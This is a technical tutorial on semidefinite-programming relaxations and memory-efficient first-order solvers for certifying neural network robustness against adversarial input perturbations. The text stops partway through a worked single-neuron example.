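# Memory-efficient first-order solvers for large semidefinite verification problems

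## The verification problem and its semidefinite relaxation

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably for every input in some region, not just the tested ones. The usual example is image classification, where changes too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. A verifier takes one picture and a limit on how far it may change, and tries to prove that every picture within the limit gets the same label.

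One way to build such proofs is semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced the version that applies to networks of any depth and tested it on networks with a few hundred hidden neurons. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, replaced the general-purpose solver with one that takes many steps, each requiring little computation, and needs far less memory. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, count semidefinite methods among the tightest known when the inputs fill a Euclidean ball, but still too computationally demanding for networks above about 10,000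 neurons.

### What there is to prove

A feedforward network computes in layers. Let x₀ be the input and xᵢ the list of neuron values, or activations, in layer i. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple function to the result. In the networks treated here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), so that

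xᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights and the vector bᵢ the constants. N is the total number of activations, inputs included.

The input region is usually a box, in which each coordinate may move by at most ε, or a ball, in which the whole input may move by at most a fixed straight-line distance. The specification φ is a function of the activations that must stay at or below zero. Verification then comes down to one number:

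opt = the maximum of φ over all inputs in the region, with the activations they produce.

The property holds exactly when opt ≤ 0.

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Let φ be the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the right class y. Proving φ ≤ 0 over the whole region shows that j never scores higher than y. With ten classes, each image has nine such specifications, and all nine must be proved to verify the image. Handling each wrong class separately takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of classes, so *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one problem. Many papers minimise −φ instead of maximising φ, which is equivalent. φ can also be nonlinear. For example, Dathathri and colleagues also bound the squared reconstruction error of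 a network that generates images.

Finding opt exactly is hard because each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it returns zero), and trying each on/off pattern separately means solving up to 2ⁿ sub-problems for n ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

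Most practical verifiers therefore solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose constraints allow every combination of activations the network can produce and some it cannot. Enlarging the feasible set cannot lower the maximum, so the relaxed maximum is an upper bound on opt. If this bound is at or below zero, the property holds. If it is positive, the property may still hold, because the excess may come entirely from the impossible combinations. Such a verifier is called sound because it never approves an unsafe network, but incomplete because it may fail to approve a safe one.

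### Checking from the other side

An attack supplies the opposite bound. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as many small steps along the sign of the gradient, each followed by a projection back into the allowed region. Aimed at φ, one step reads

x₀ ← Π( x₀ + α · sign ∇φ(x₀) ),

with α the step size and Π the projection, and the attacker usually repeats the run from several random starting points. Every point it visits is a real input, so the value of φ there is a lower bound on opt. A positive value settles the matter: the network is not robust at that image. A negative one settles much less. As Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, points out, a failed attack is no proof of robustness, because a stronger attack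 may come along later.

Over a test set, the two bounds become percentages. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, and the PGD bound is the share that survive the attack. The true robust share lies between them. When the two bounds are far apart, it is not obvious which one is loose. Raghunathan and colleagues examined this for their own method. After the PGD attack, the correct class still led by 4.5 on average for images they could certify, but by only 1.2 for those they could not, so a better attack may succeed on some of the uncertified images.

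### Why linear relaxations struggle

The most common relaxation is a linear program (LP), which treats each ReLU separately. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The tightest linear constraints on its output z are

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

and they enclose the bent graph of ReLU in a triangle. With l = −1 and u = 1, an input of 0 should give an output of 0, but the triangle permits anything up to ½. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron cannot switch, its graph over that range is a straight line, and the relaxation loses nothing.

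So the LP does well on networks whose neurons rarely switch, and training can produce such networks. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the network trained with an LP bound, about 20% of the hidden neurons could switch on a typical input, and the LP certified 78% of test images. In the network trained with a different certificate, 75% could switch, and the LP certified 3% of test images.

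Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether better solving would help. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any such layer-by-layer method could give. On their MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1, the optimal LP verified about 83% of images when training had included an LP bound, close to the PGD bound of 87%. When the same architecture was trained against PGD attacks instead, the optimal LP verified only 38%, while the PGD bound was 84%. An exact solver with an hour per problem reached 66% on that second network, so much of the shortfall came from the relaxation rather than the network.

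The barrier applies only to the triangle relaxation, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time. Ball-shaped regions add a separate difficulty. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SDP-CROWN* that the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so replacing the ball with a box may mean verifying against much larger attacks than necessary.

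This matters most for verification-agnostic networks, which are trained without any loss term or constraint to make them easier to verify. Most networks in use are of this kind.

### ReLU in quadratic form

Raghunathan and colleagues started by rewriting ReLU without the "max". The statement z = ReLU(x) is equivalent to three inequalities:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z(z − x) ≤ 0.

The first two constraints make both factors of the product non-negative, so the third forces the product to be zero. Then z is either 0 or x, and the first two constraints require it to be the larger of these. The 2018 paper uses an equality for the third constraint. For actual numbers the two forms are equivalent, and the inequality lets all the constraints share one sign rule later. Inside a network, x is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the third constraint is quadratic in the activations.

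Known bounds fit the same mould. The pair l ≤ x ≤ u holds exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

A ball-shaped input region is already a quadratic inequality. Bounds on the hidden layers are redundant in the exact problem, because the network's equations imply them, but not after relaxation. Raghunathan and colleagues report that without these bounds, their method certified less than a tenth of the test images.

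### From products to a matrix

No approximation has entered so far, and the problem is as hard as before. The next step, known as Shor's relaxation, makes it tractable. Stack the number 1 and all the activations into one long vector v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are the products of every pair of entries of v. Each quadratic constraint on the activations is now a linear constraint on the entries of P. For one neuron with input x and output z, the matrix is

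| | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | x | z |
| **x** | x | X | Y |
| **z** | z | Y | Z |

where X stands for x², Y for xz and Z for z². The condition z(z − x) ≤ 0 becomes Z ≤ Y.

The remaining constraints ensure that P is a table of products. Since its top-left entry is 1, it is enough to require that P have rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column, and that it be positive semidefinite. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so, negative if the direction reverses. A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite if none of its eigenvalues is negative or, equivalently, if wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w.

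Only the rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation drops it. The matrices that satisfy the remaining constraints form a convex set (the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set), and maximising a linear function over this set is a semidefinite program (SDP). Its optimum is an upper bound on opt. The SDP is large, since P has (N + 1)² entries, about 100 million for 10,000 activations.

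A linear bound on a single neuron limits its output in terms of its own input and has no term for the product of two neurons' values. The matrix P has an entry for every such product, and because P must be positive semidefinite, these entries constrain one another. Raising one activation towards its upper bound therefore restricts the others.

A small network from the 2018 paper shows the difference. Its two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −ε and ε, its two hidden neurons compute z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and φ is z₁ + z₂. The true maximum of φ is 2ε.

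- In the LP, each neuron's input ranges over ±2ε, so the triangles allow z₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ε and z₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ε. Adding them gives x₁ + 2ε, which reaches 3ε.
- In the SDP, let A and B be the combinations of matrix entries that stand for (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². The constraints imply z₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂ + √A) and z₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + √B). Either A or B alone could be as large as 4ε², which would reproduce the LP's ceiling. But A + B is twice the sum of the entries for x₁² and x₂², hence at most 4ε² in total. The best compromise is A = B = 2ε², and the bound is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε.

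The SDP bound's advantage over the LP bound can grow with network size. For one hidden layer of m neurons, d inputs between −1 and 1, and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the LP bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). When m = d, the LP bound therefore grows at least as fast as d², while the SDP bound grows no faster than d^1.5.

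The leftover 0.41ε in the example is a relaxation gap, the looseness that remains even after a solver has found the exact optimum of the relaxed problem. Sometimes there is no gap. For the related problem of finding the smallest input change that brings the output within a set distance of a target, Zhang proved that the SDP is exact for one hidden layer under mild conditions, and explained why it is usually loose for several. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) still finds significant gaps in the 2018 relaxation on small networks, and tightens it by also requiring the matrix entries to be non-negative.

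### Multipliers and weak duality

There is a second route to an upper bound, and it never needs the matrix P. Write every constraint in the form hₖ(x) ≤ 0, where x now stands for all the activations together. Give each constraint a weight λₖ ≥ 0, its Lagrange multiplier, and move the constraints into the objective:

L(x, λ) = φ(x) − Σₖ λₖhₖ(x).

If x satisfies the constraints and the weights λₖ are non-negative, every term −λₖhₖ(x) is zero or positive, so L(x, λ) is at least φ(x). The unconstrained maximum of L over all x is therefore at least opt. This is weak duality. The dual problem is to choose the non-negative weights that make this bound smallest. Dathathri and colleagues proved that the optimum of the dual, in the form they solve, equals that of the 2018 SDP when both use the same constraints.

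One neuron is enough to see it work. Maximise z = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1; the answer is obviously 1. Put weight a on z(z − x) ≤ 0 and weight b on x² − 1 ≤ 0, and leave the other constraints out:

L = z − a·z(z − x) − b(x² − 1).

With a = b = 1, the maximum of L over all real x and z is 4/3, which is a correct bound but not the best one. Lowering b to ½ reduces the bound to 1. A solver that stopped at a = b = 1 would therefore have an optimisation gap of 1/3. Further steps could remove this gap, unlike a relaxation gap, which remains however long the solver runs. Lowering b again to ¼ makes L unbounded, so the bound becomes infinite, which is valid but useless.

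## What an interior-point solver costs

For a small network, the simplest way to get the SDP bound is to run a standard solver on the relaxation, which finds the matrix P and the best multipliers together. The usual packages, including the commercial MOSEK and the open-source SDPA, use interior-point methods, which take few steps but must solve a large linear system at each one. The time and memory needed for a step depend on n, the number of rows of P (n = N + 1), and m, the number of constraints.

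### Inside one step

An interior-point method replaces the condition that P be positive semidefinite with a penalty. The modified problem is to maximise

⟨C, P⟩ + μ log det P, subject to ⟨Aₖ, P⟩ = bₖ for k = 1, …, m.

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of A and B, C encodes φ, and each Aₖ encodes one constraint. Adding a non-negative slack variable turns an inequality into an equality. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm falls to minus infinity as any eigenvalue approaches zero. This keeps every iterate strictly inside the set of positive semidefinite matrices. As the solver lowers μ in stages, the solutions approach the optimum of the SDP.

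At each stage the solver approximates the penalty by a quadratic function. The best point of that approximation comes from a linear system with one unknown per constraint:

Hy = r, where Hⱼₖ = ⟨Aⱼ, W Aₖ W⟩.

The n×n matrix W comes from the current iterate and has no zeros to exploit. H is therefore dense too, even when each constraint involves only a few activations. The solver stores H and factors it into two triangular matrices, which make the system easy to solve. Zhang and Lavaei (2017), in *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs*, give the cost of this standard procedure, up to constant factors, as

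time: n³m + n²m² + m³, memory: n² + m².

The first two terms of the time come from building H, and the third comes from factoring it. Chiu and Zhang (2024), in *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming*, say that the solver usually takes 50 to 100 steps.

### Why the published costs disagree

Dathathri and colleagues say interior-point methods take O(n⁶) time and O(n⁴) memory. Chiu and colleagues say SDP verification takes O(n³) time. Both figures follow from the formula above, but for different problems.

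A symmetric n×n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, so an SDP can have at most that many independent equality constraints. When m equals this maximum, m² is of order n⁴ and m³ is of order n⁶, which are the 2020 figures. These are the worst case for SDPs in general, and Chiu and Zhang estimated in 2024 that they limit n to about 200.

The 2018 relaxation has far fewer constraints: at most four for each hidden neuron, one for each input, and one that sets the top-left entry of P to 1. So m grows in proportion to n, and the formula gives n⁴ time and n² memory.

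Reaching cubic time requires changing the problem or the solver. The relaxation that Chiu and colleagues describe changes the problem by giving each neuron its own 3×3 matrix. Since m is still proportional to n, every term in the computation time is then at most of order n³. However, this relaxation drops the products of different neurons' values, so under a ball-shaped input region, only the limit on the sum of squares still couples the inputs. The alternative is to keep the large matrix and solve Hy = r iteratively, without forming H. Chiu and Zhang (2024) show that this can reduce a step to n³ time and n² memory, provided that the solution has low rank and the constraints allow fast matrix products.

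| Problem and solver | Time per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One n×n matrix, m proportional to n² | n⁶ | n⁴ |
| One n×n matrix, m proportional to n (the 2018 relaxation) | n⁴ | n² |
| Many 3×3 matrices, m proportional to n | n³ | n² |
| One n×n matrix, low-rank solution, iterative solve | n³ | n² |

Dathathri and colleagues estimate that an interior-point solver needs about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. This matches the worst case, where n = 10,000 and m is about 50 million. Half of the symmetric matrix H then has 1.25 × 10¹⁵ entries, which take up 10 petabytes at eight bytes each. With four constraints per activation instead, m is 40,000 and half of H takes up 6.4 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. Each n×n matrix adds another 0.8 gigabytes.

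In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) give a smaller example. An MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs already needs a 986×986 matrix, which they say is near MOSEK's limit. H would take almost a terabyte in the worst case. But with about 1,600 constraints, half of H takes only 10 megabytes, so memory cannot be what makes a problem of this size hard.

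The 2018 experiments support the lower count. Raghunathan and colleagues ran MOSEK on networks with more than 1,100 activations, and the average computation took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor. The worst case would have required well over a terabyte of memory.

The number of constraints can still grow quadratically in practice. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues require every entry of P to be non-negative, which adds about n²/2 constraints. Memory also grows as n⁴ if a modelling tool passes each entry of P to the solver as a free variable, because the linear system then has one unknown per entry.

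### Splitting the matrix by layer

Time is the tighter limit for the 2018 relaxation, and the structure of the network can be used to reduce it. Every constraint involves either one layer or two neighbouring layers, so the entries of P that pair non-neighbouring layers, such as layers 1 and 5, appear in no constraint. They don't appear in φ either, so the solver can drop them and work with a chain of smaller matrices, each covering the constant 1 and two neighbouring layers. Each small matrix must be positive semidefinite, and neighbouring matrices must have equal values in the entries they share. A matrix completion theorem then guarantees that the missing entries can be filled in to give a positive semidefinite P, so the relaxation stays just as tight. The technique is called chordal decomposition, after the class of graphs for which the theorem holds. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions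 for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) describes the smaller problems as often easier for general-purpose interior-point solvers.

Boyer and colleagues timed both versions with MOSEK on a machine with a 64-core processor and 264 GB of memory. Two of their networks, 9x100 and 9x200, classify MNIST digits and have nine layers, with 100 and 200 neurons per layer respectively. The third classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. All three were adversarially trained with PGD. Each time below is the mean for checking one image against all wrong classes, and each count is the number of certified images out of those classified correctly.

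| Network | One matrix | Layer-wise | Layer-wise, 10% of product cuts | One SDP for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x100, ε = 0.026 | 6,717 s | 559 s; 41 of 96 | 3,699 s; 41 of 96 | 5,896 s; 25 of 96 |
| 9x200, ε = 0.015 | 48,817 s | 906 s; 56 of 100 | 12,184 s; 56 of 100 | 5,054 s; 71 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.001 | solver failed | 72,136 s | 92,776 s | 2,091 s; 121 of 139 |

The one-matrix times for the MNIST networks come from only 30 images each, and the two layer-wise times for CIFAR-100 from a single image.

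Splitting made the solver 12 times faster on 9x100 and 54 times faster on 9x200, where the time per image fell from more than 13 hours to 15 minutes. Much of the speedup comes from smaller matrices. For 9x200, P has roughly 2,600 rows before inactive neurons are removed. After the split, the largest matrix covers the 784 pixels and the first 200 neurons and has 985 rows, and the others have about 400.

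The one-matrix times also allow a rough check on the formula. Between the two MNIST networks, n grows by about half and the time by a factor of seven, which corresponds to a power of n between 4 and 5. Two networks with different values of ε are weak evidence for an exponent. Still, extrapolating to 10,000 activations gives between two weeks and two months for each wrong class, so the undecomposed problem would be impractical to solve even with enough memory.

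### One problem for all classes

The layer-wise solver still needs a separate SDP for each wrong class, which is why a single CIFAR-100 image took 20 hours. Boyer and colleagues merge these problems by adding a variable βⱼ for each wrong class j. Exactly one βⱼ equals 1 and the rest are 0. In the maximising convention, their specification becomes

φ = Σⱼ βⱼ · (score of class j) − (score of the right class).

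Its maximum is the largest value any separate specification can reach, so a single non-positive upper bound certifies the image. Requiring βⱼ to be 0 or 1 is the same as requiring βⱼ² = βⱼ, and the SDP relaxes this equation like the other quadratic constraints. Only the last matrix in the chain grows, by one row per wrong class.

Solving one problem instead of many leaves time for extra constraints. Each product cut in the table is a valid quadratic inequality obtained by multiplying two valid linear ones. The merged problem included all the cuts for 9x100 and CIFAR-100 and 60% of them for 9x200, while the class-by-class version could include only 10%.

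The authors also remove stable neurons, which cannot switch on or off anywhere in the input region. They drop neurons that are always off and replace each always-on neuron with the weighted sum of the previous layer that it equals. This replacement creates products between non-adjacent layers, for which the chain of matrices has no entries. The authors use linear upper and lower bounds in place of those products, which loses some tightness. When always-on neurons outnumbered the switching ones by more than 1.5 to 1, removing them cut the merged problem's running time by over 60%.

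With ten classes, merging had mixed results. On 9x100 it took ten times as long as the plain layer-wise method and certified 16 fewer images. On 9x200 it certified 15 more, though the additional cuts may be the reason. The case for merging is much stronger with 100 classes, where it reduced the running time from 20 hours to 35 minutes.

### Depth and the vanishing interior

An interior-point method also needs the SDP to be strictly feasible, meaning that some matrix satisfies all the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. This is because the penalty μ log det P is finite only at such matrices. Without them, the best multipliers may also be infinitely large, and the solver's stopping test, which compares the primal and dual values, becomes unreliable.

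Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that deep networks tend to lose this property. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and shrank the images to 5×5 pixels so that they could compute with 512-bit numbers. For each of 50 problems per dataset and depth, they looked for the feasible P with the largest minimum eigenvalue. On MNIST, this eigenvalue averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers, 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight, and zero up to numerical error from ten layers on. The share of these computations that finished fell from 98% at eight layers to 18% at ten and 0% at sixteen.

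Part of the explanation is that the smallest eigenvalue of P cannot exceed its smallest diagonal entry, and the diagonal entry for a neuron stands for the square of its value. If the known upper bound on a neuron is zero, the constraints force that entry to zero, so P has a zero eigenvalue. Solvers usually delete such neurons beforehand, but bounds that are quick to compute do not find all of them. Ueda and colleagues prove that the diagonal entry must also be small for a neuron with very small incoming weights and bias. A deeper network has more neurons, and a single one of either kind is enough to make the smallest eigenvalue zero or small. The proof does not show how fast the interior shrinks with depth, so the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

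The authors then tested five remedies on full-size MNIST images. They used SDPA at ordinary precision and counted a problem as solved when the primal and dual values agreed to within 10⁻⁶. Two remedies helped. One allows an error of up to 0.01 in the ReLU equation z(z − x) = 0, and the other removes the upper and lower bounds on the hidden layers.

| Layers | 2018 relaxation | Layer-wise | ReLU equation loosened | Hidden bounds deleted |
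|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Rescaling the matrix, rescaling the network's weights, and allowing slightly negative neuron outputs made little difference. Loosening the ReLU equation noticeably weakened the resulting bounds. Deleting the hidden bounds weakened the resulting bounds only a little, and the authors conclude that the hidden bounds do more harm than good.

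That conclusion conflicts with the 2018 experiments, in which the method certified almost nothing without the bounds, but the two studies measured different things. Ueda and colleagues compared optimal values on very narrow networks, and only on problems that every method could solve, which excluded the deepest networks. Raghunathan and colleagues counted certified images on a network with layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. For networks of realistic width, deleting the bounds is worth trying only after the ordinary version has failed.

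It is also unclear how often the problem matters in practice. Ueda and colleagues checked one problem on each of four networks from earlier verification papers and report a vanishing interior in all four. But for two of the three two-layer networks, the computed eigenvalue was positive and larger than the average in their own two-layer experiments. Boyer and colleagues used MOSEK to obtain certificates for dozens of images on nine-layer networks. Ueda and colleagues avoided MOSEK because it tolerates small violations of the constraints. That tolerance may explain why the solver finishes, but it also means its output needs checking before it counts as a proof.

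Ueda and colleagues did not test first-order methods, but they expect them to be affected even more because they lack the second-order information that guides an interior-point step. A missing interior could slow a dual-only method's progress towards the best bound, but any bound already found would remain valid because weak duality holds for any non-negative multipliers.

### When it is still the better choice

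An interior-point solver is a good first choice when the network has fewer than about ten layers and the largest matrix, after splitting by layer, has no more than about a thousand rows. At that size, computing a certificate takes minutes on an ordinary processor, and there are no step sizes to tune. When there are many classes, solving the merged problem keeps the time manageable.

An interior-point solver is also better when accuracy matters. Its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, whereas for first-order methods it grows with a power of the accuracy. If the optimum of the relaxation lies just below zero, a small optimisation gap can determine whether the property is proved. This accuracy also makes interior-point solvers useful as a reference. Dathathri and colleagues compared SDP-FO, their first-order solver, with MOSEK on small networks to see how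 much of the looseness came from stopping early. SDP-FO's bounds were only slightly worse, which suggested that the looseness came mainly from the relaxation.

For convolutional networks with 10,000 or more activations, the options are instead SDP-FO, whose memory use grows only in proportion to N, and solvers that store P as a product of thin matrices.

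## Building a dual bound that is valid at every step

SDP-FO searches over the multipliers alone, without forming the matrix P, and gets its bound from weak duality. But the maximum of L over x is often infinite, as in the earlier one-neuron example with b = ¼, and multipliers that make it infinite give no usable bound. A method that takes thousands of rough steps would keep reaching such multipliers. Dathathri and colleagues therefore changed the objective so that any non-negative multipliers give a finite bound, which requires one eigenvalue computation.

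### The Lagrangian, term by term

Take two neighbouring layers with activations x and z, where z = ReLU(Wx + b), and suppose that l ≤ x ≤ u. The quadratic form of ReLU and the known activation bounds give four groups of constraints. Each group gets a vector of non-negative multipliers, with one entry per neuron, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication:

- z ≥ 0, with multipliers α
- z ≥ Wx + b, with multipliers β
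- z ⊙ (z − Wx − b) ≤ 0, with multipliers γ
- (x − l) ⊙ (x − u) ≤ 0, with multipliers δ

As before, each constraint h ≤ 0 contributes a term −λh, so

L = φ + αᵀz + βᵀ(z − Wx − b) − γᵀ[z ⊙ (z − Wx − b)] − δᵀ[(x − l) ⊙ (x − u)],

with the last four terms repeated for every layer. Nothing here has a power higher than two. If x now stands for all the activations and λ for all the multipliers, then

L(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½xᵀH(λ)x,

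where c is a number, g a vector and H a symmetric matrix. Expanding the brackets shows what each group contributes:

| Multipliers | To c | To g | To H |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | nothing | α for z | nothing |
| β | −βᵀb | β for z, −Wᵀβ for x | nothing |
| γ | nothing | γ ⊙ b for z | −2 diag(γ) for z with z, diag(γ)W for z with x |
| δ | −δᵀ(l ⊙ u) | (l + u) ⊙ δ for x | −2 diag(δ) for x with x |

Here diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix with entries γ. The specification adds its own coefficients. A difference of two class scores affects only c and g, while a squared reconstruction error also affects H. A ball-shaped input region adds one more quadratic constraint, with a single multiplier.

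Every entry in the table is linear in the multipliers, which makes the final objective convex. The weights appear in H only in the blocks that pair neighbouring layers, so multiplying a vector by H amounts to passing it through the network's layers.

The signs need care. In the paper by Dathathri and colleagues, the displayed Lagrangian has the opposite sign on all four constraint terms, which would suit a minimisation. Used as printed, it can produce a false proof. Take one neuron z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and let φ = z − x/2, whose true maximum is ½. Set α = β = ½ and the other multipliers to zero. The wrong-signed Lagrangian is

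z − x/2 − ½z + ½(x − z) = 0,

so its maximum is zero, and a verifier would accept the false statement φ ≤ 0. With the correct signs, the same multipliers give 2z − x, which can reach 3 when |x| and |z| are at most 1. That bound is loose but true. The error does not spread to the rest of the derivation, which uses only the general form with c, g and H.

### Scaling every activation to [−1, 1]

Bound propagation supplies limits l and u for every activation before the solver starts. Let m be the midpoints of these intervals and r their half-widths, and write x = m + r ⊙ x̄. Each entry of x̄ then lies between −1 and 1. With R = diag(r), the substitution changes the coefficients to

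c + gᵀm + ½mᵀHm,  R(g + Hm),  RHR,

all still linear in λ apart from constants. An activation with r = 0 cannot vary, so it becomes a constant. From here on, x, c, g and H refer to the scaled problem, in which each bound constraint reads x² ≤ 1.

No activation the network can produce lies outside the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so the maximum of L need only cover the box:

opt ≤ max over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 of L(x, λ).

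This is finite for every λ, but it is hard to compute because H may have positive eigenvalues, and the quadratic may then have many local maxima at the corners of the box. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, met the same obstacle in an earlier relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. They compared it to MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The standard way to approximate MAXCUT is a semidefinite relaxation, which also works here.

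### A second set of multipliers

Put a 1 in front of the activations to get the vector v = (1, x), and collect g and H into one matrix with N + 1 rows:

M(λ) = [ 0, gᵀ ; g, H ],

where the semicolon separates the top row from the rest. Then L = c + ½vᵀMv, since vᵀMv = 2gᵀx + xᵀHx.

Inside the box, every entry of v satisfies vᵢ² ≤ 1. The multipliers δ already cover this fact, so stating it again is redundant, but the repetition turns out to be useful. Give each of the N + 1 inequalities a weight κᵢ ≥ 0, numbered from 0 to N. The sum ½Σκᵢ(1 − vᵢ²) is then never negative, and adding it to L gives

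L ≤ c + ½vᵀMv + ½Σκᵢ(1 − vᵢ²) = c + ½Σκᵢ − ½vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v.

Suppose that diag(κ) − M is positive semidefinite, written diag(κ) − M ⪰ 0. The last term then cannot be positive, whatever v is, and dropping it leaves a bound with no x in it:

opt ≤ c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ whenever diag(κ) − M(λ) ⪰ 0.

So the hard maximisation over x is gone. What remains is a minimisation over λ and κ, subject to non-negativity and one matrix condition.

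When H = 0, the best κ has a simple formula. The matrix condition reduces to κ₀ ≥ Σgᵢ²/κᵢ, with the sum over i from 1 to N. At the smallest allowed κ₀, each activation adds κᵢ + gᵢ²/κᵢ to Σκᵢ, which is smallest when κᵢ = |gᵢ|. The bound becomes c + Σ|gᵢ|, the maximum of a linear function over the box. For a linear φ with every λ at zero, the activation bounds alone imply this result, and SDP-FO starts from this bound.

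### Repairing a violation with one eigenvalue

The matrix condition is difficult to maintain because a first-order method moves λ and κ by small amounts at each step, and almost any move may break it. The standard remedy is projection, which replaces the new point with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. But λ and κ both appear in the matrix, so finding the nearest admissible pair is itself a semidefinite problem, and solving one at every step would defeat the purpose of using a first-order method.

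Dathathri and colleagues avoid the projection by repairing κ inside the objective. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ). If it is −0.3, adding 0.3 to every κᵢ adds 0.3 times the identity matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by 0.3. The smallest is now zero, so the condition holds. If λ_min was not negative in the first place, no repair is necessary. Substituting the repaired κ into the bound gives the SDP-FO objective:

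f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½ Σᵢ [κᵢ − min(λ_min, 0)]⁺,

where i runs from 0 to N and [t]⁺ means max(t, 0). As long as κ is non-negative, the bracket changes nothing. Should an entry of κ stray far below zero, the bracket would only raise it, which cannot break the condition. (The paper's pseudocode omits the factor ½ in front of the sum, which makes the bound looser but not wrong.)

The only constraints left are λ ≥ 0 and κ ≥ 0, and projecting onto these means setting negative entries to zero. The objective f is convex. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends linearly on some variables is a concave function of them, so its negative is convex, and the remaining operations preserve convexity. The solver therefore cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. However, f has kinks where several eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue.

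Every value of f is an upper bound on opt, because it is the value of c + ½Σκᵢ at a pair that satisfies the condition. The solver can therefore stop at any time and report the lowest value so far, or stop as soon as a value reaches zero or less, which proves the property. In the primal problem, a matrix P that satisfies all the constraints gives a value at or below the optimum of the SDP, so it cannot prove the property until the solver has found the optimum.

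The bound is valid only if the limits l and u are correct and the computed λ_min is no larger than its true value. An iterative eigenvalue method does not ensure the second condition.

The repair can make the bound much looser. It raises all N + 1 entries of κ by the same amount, so a violation of size s adds ½(N + 1)s to the bound. With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of −0.001 adds about 5, which is more than the average lead of 4.5 on the images that Raghunathan and colleagues certified. Much of the solver's work is driving tiny negative eigenvalues closer to zero.

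### One neuron, worked through

The neuron from the sign example is small enough to check by hand. It has z = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and φ = z − x/2. The largest value of φ is ½, reached at x = 1, where z = 1, and at x = −1, where z = 0. We use the bound |z| ≤ 1 instead of the tighter 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 so that neither variable needs scaling.

Two multipliers are enough: γ for z(z − x) ≤ 0 and δ for x² ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is

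L = z − x/2 − γz(z − x) − δ(x² − 1),

so c = δ, g = (−½, 1), and, with rows in the order 1, x, z,

| M | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −½ | 1 |
| **x** | −½ | −2δ | γ |
| **z** | 1 | γ | −2γ |

Here are five choices of multipliers and the bounds they give:

| γ | δ | κ = (κ₀, κ₁, κ₂) | λ_min of diag(κ) − M | Bound f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −1.118 | 1.68 |
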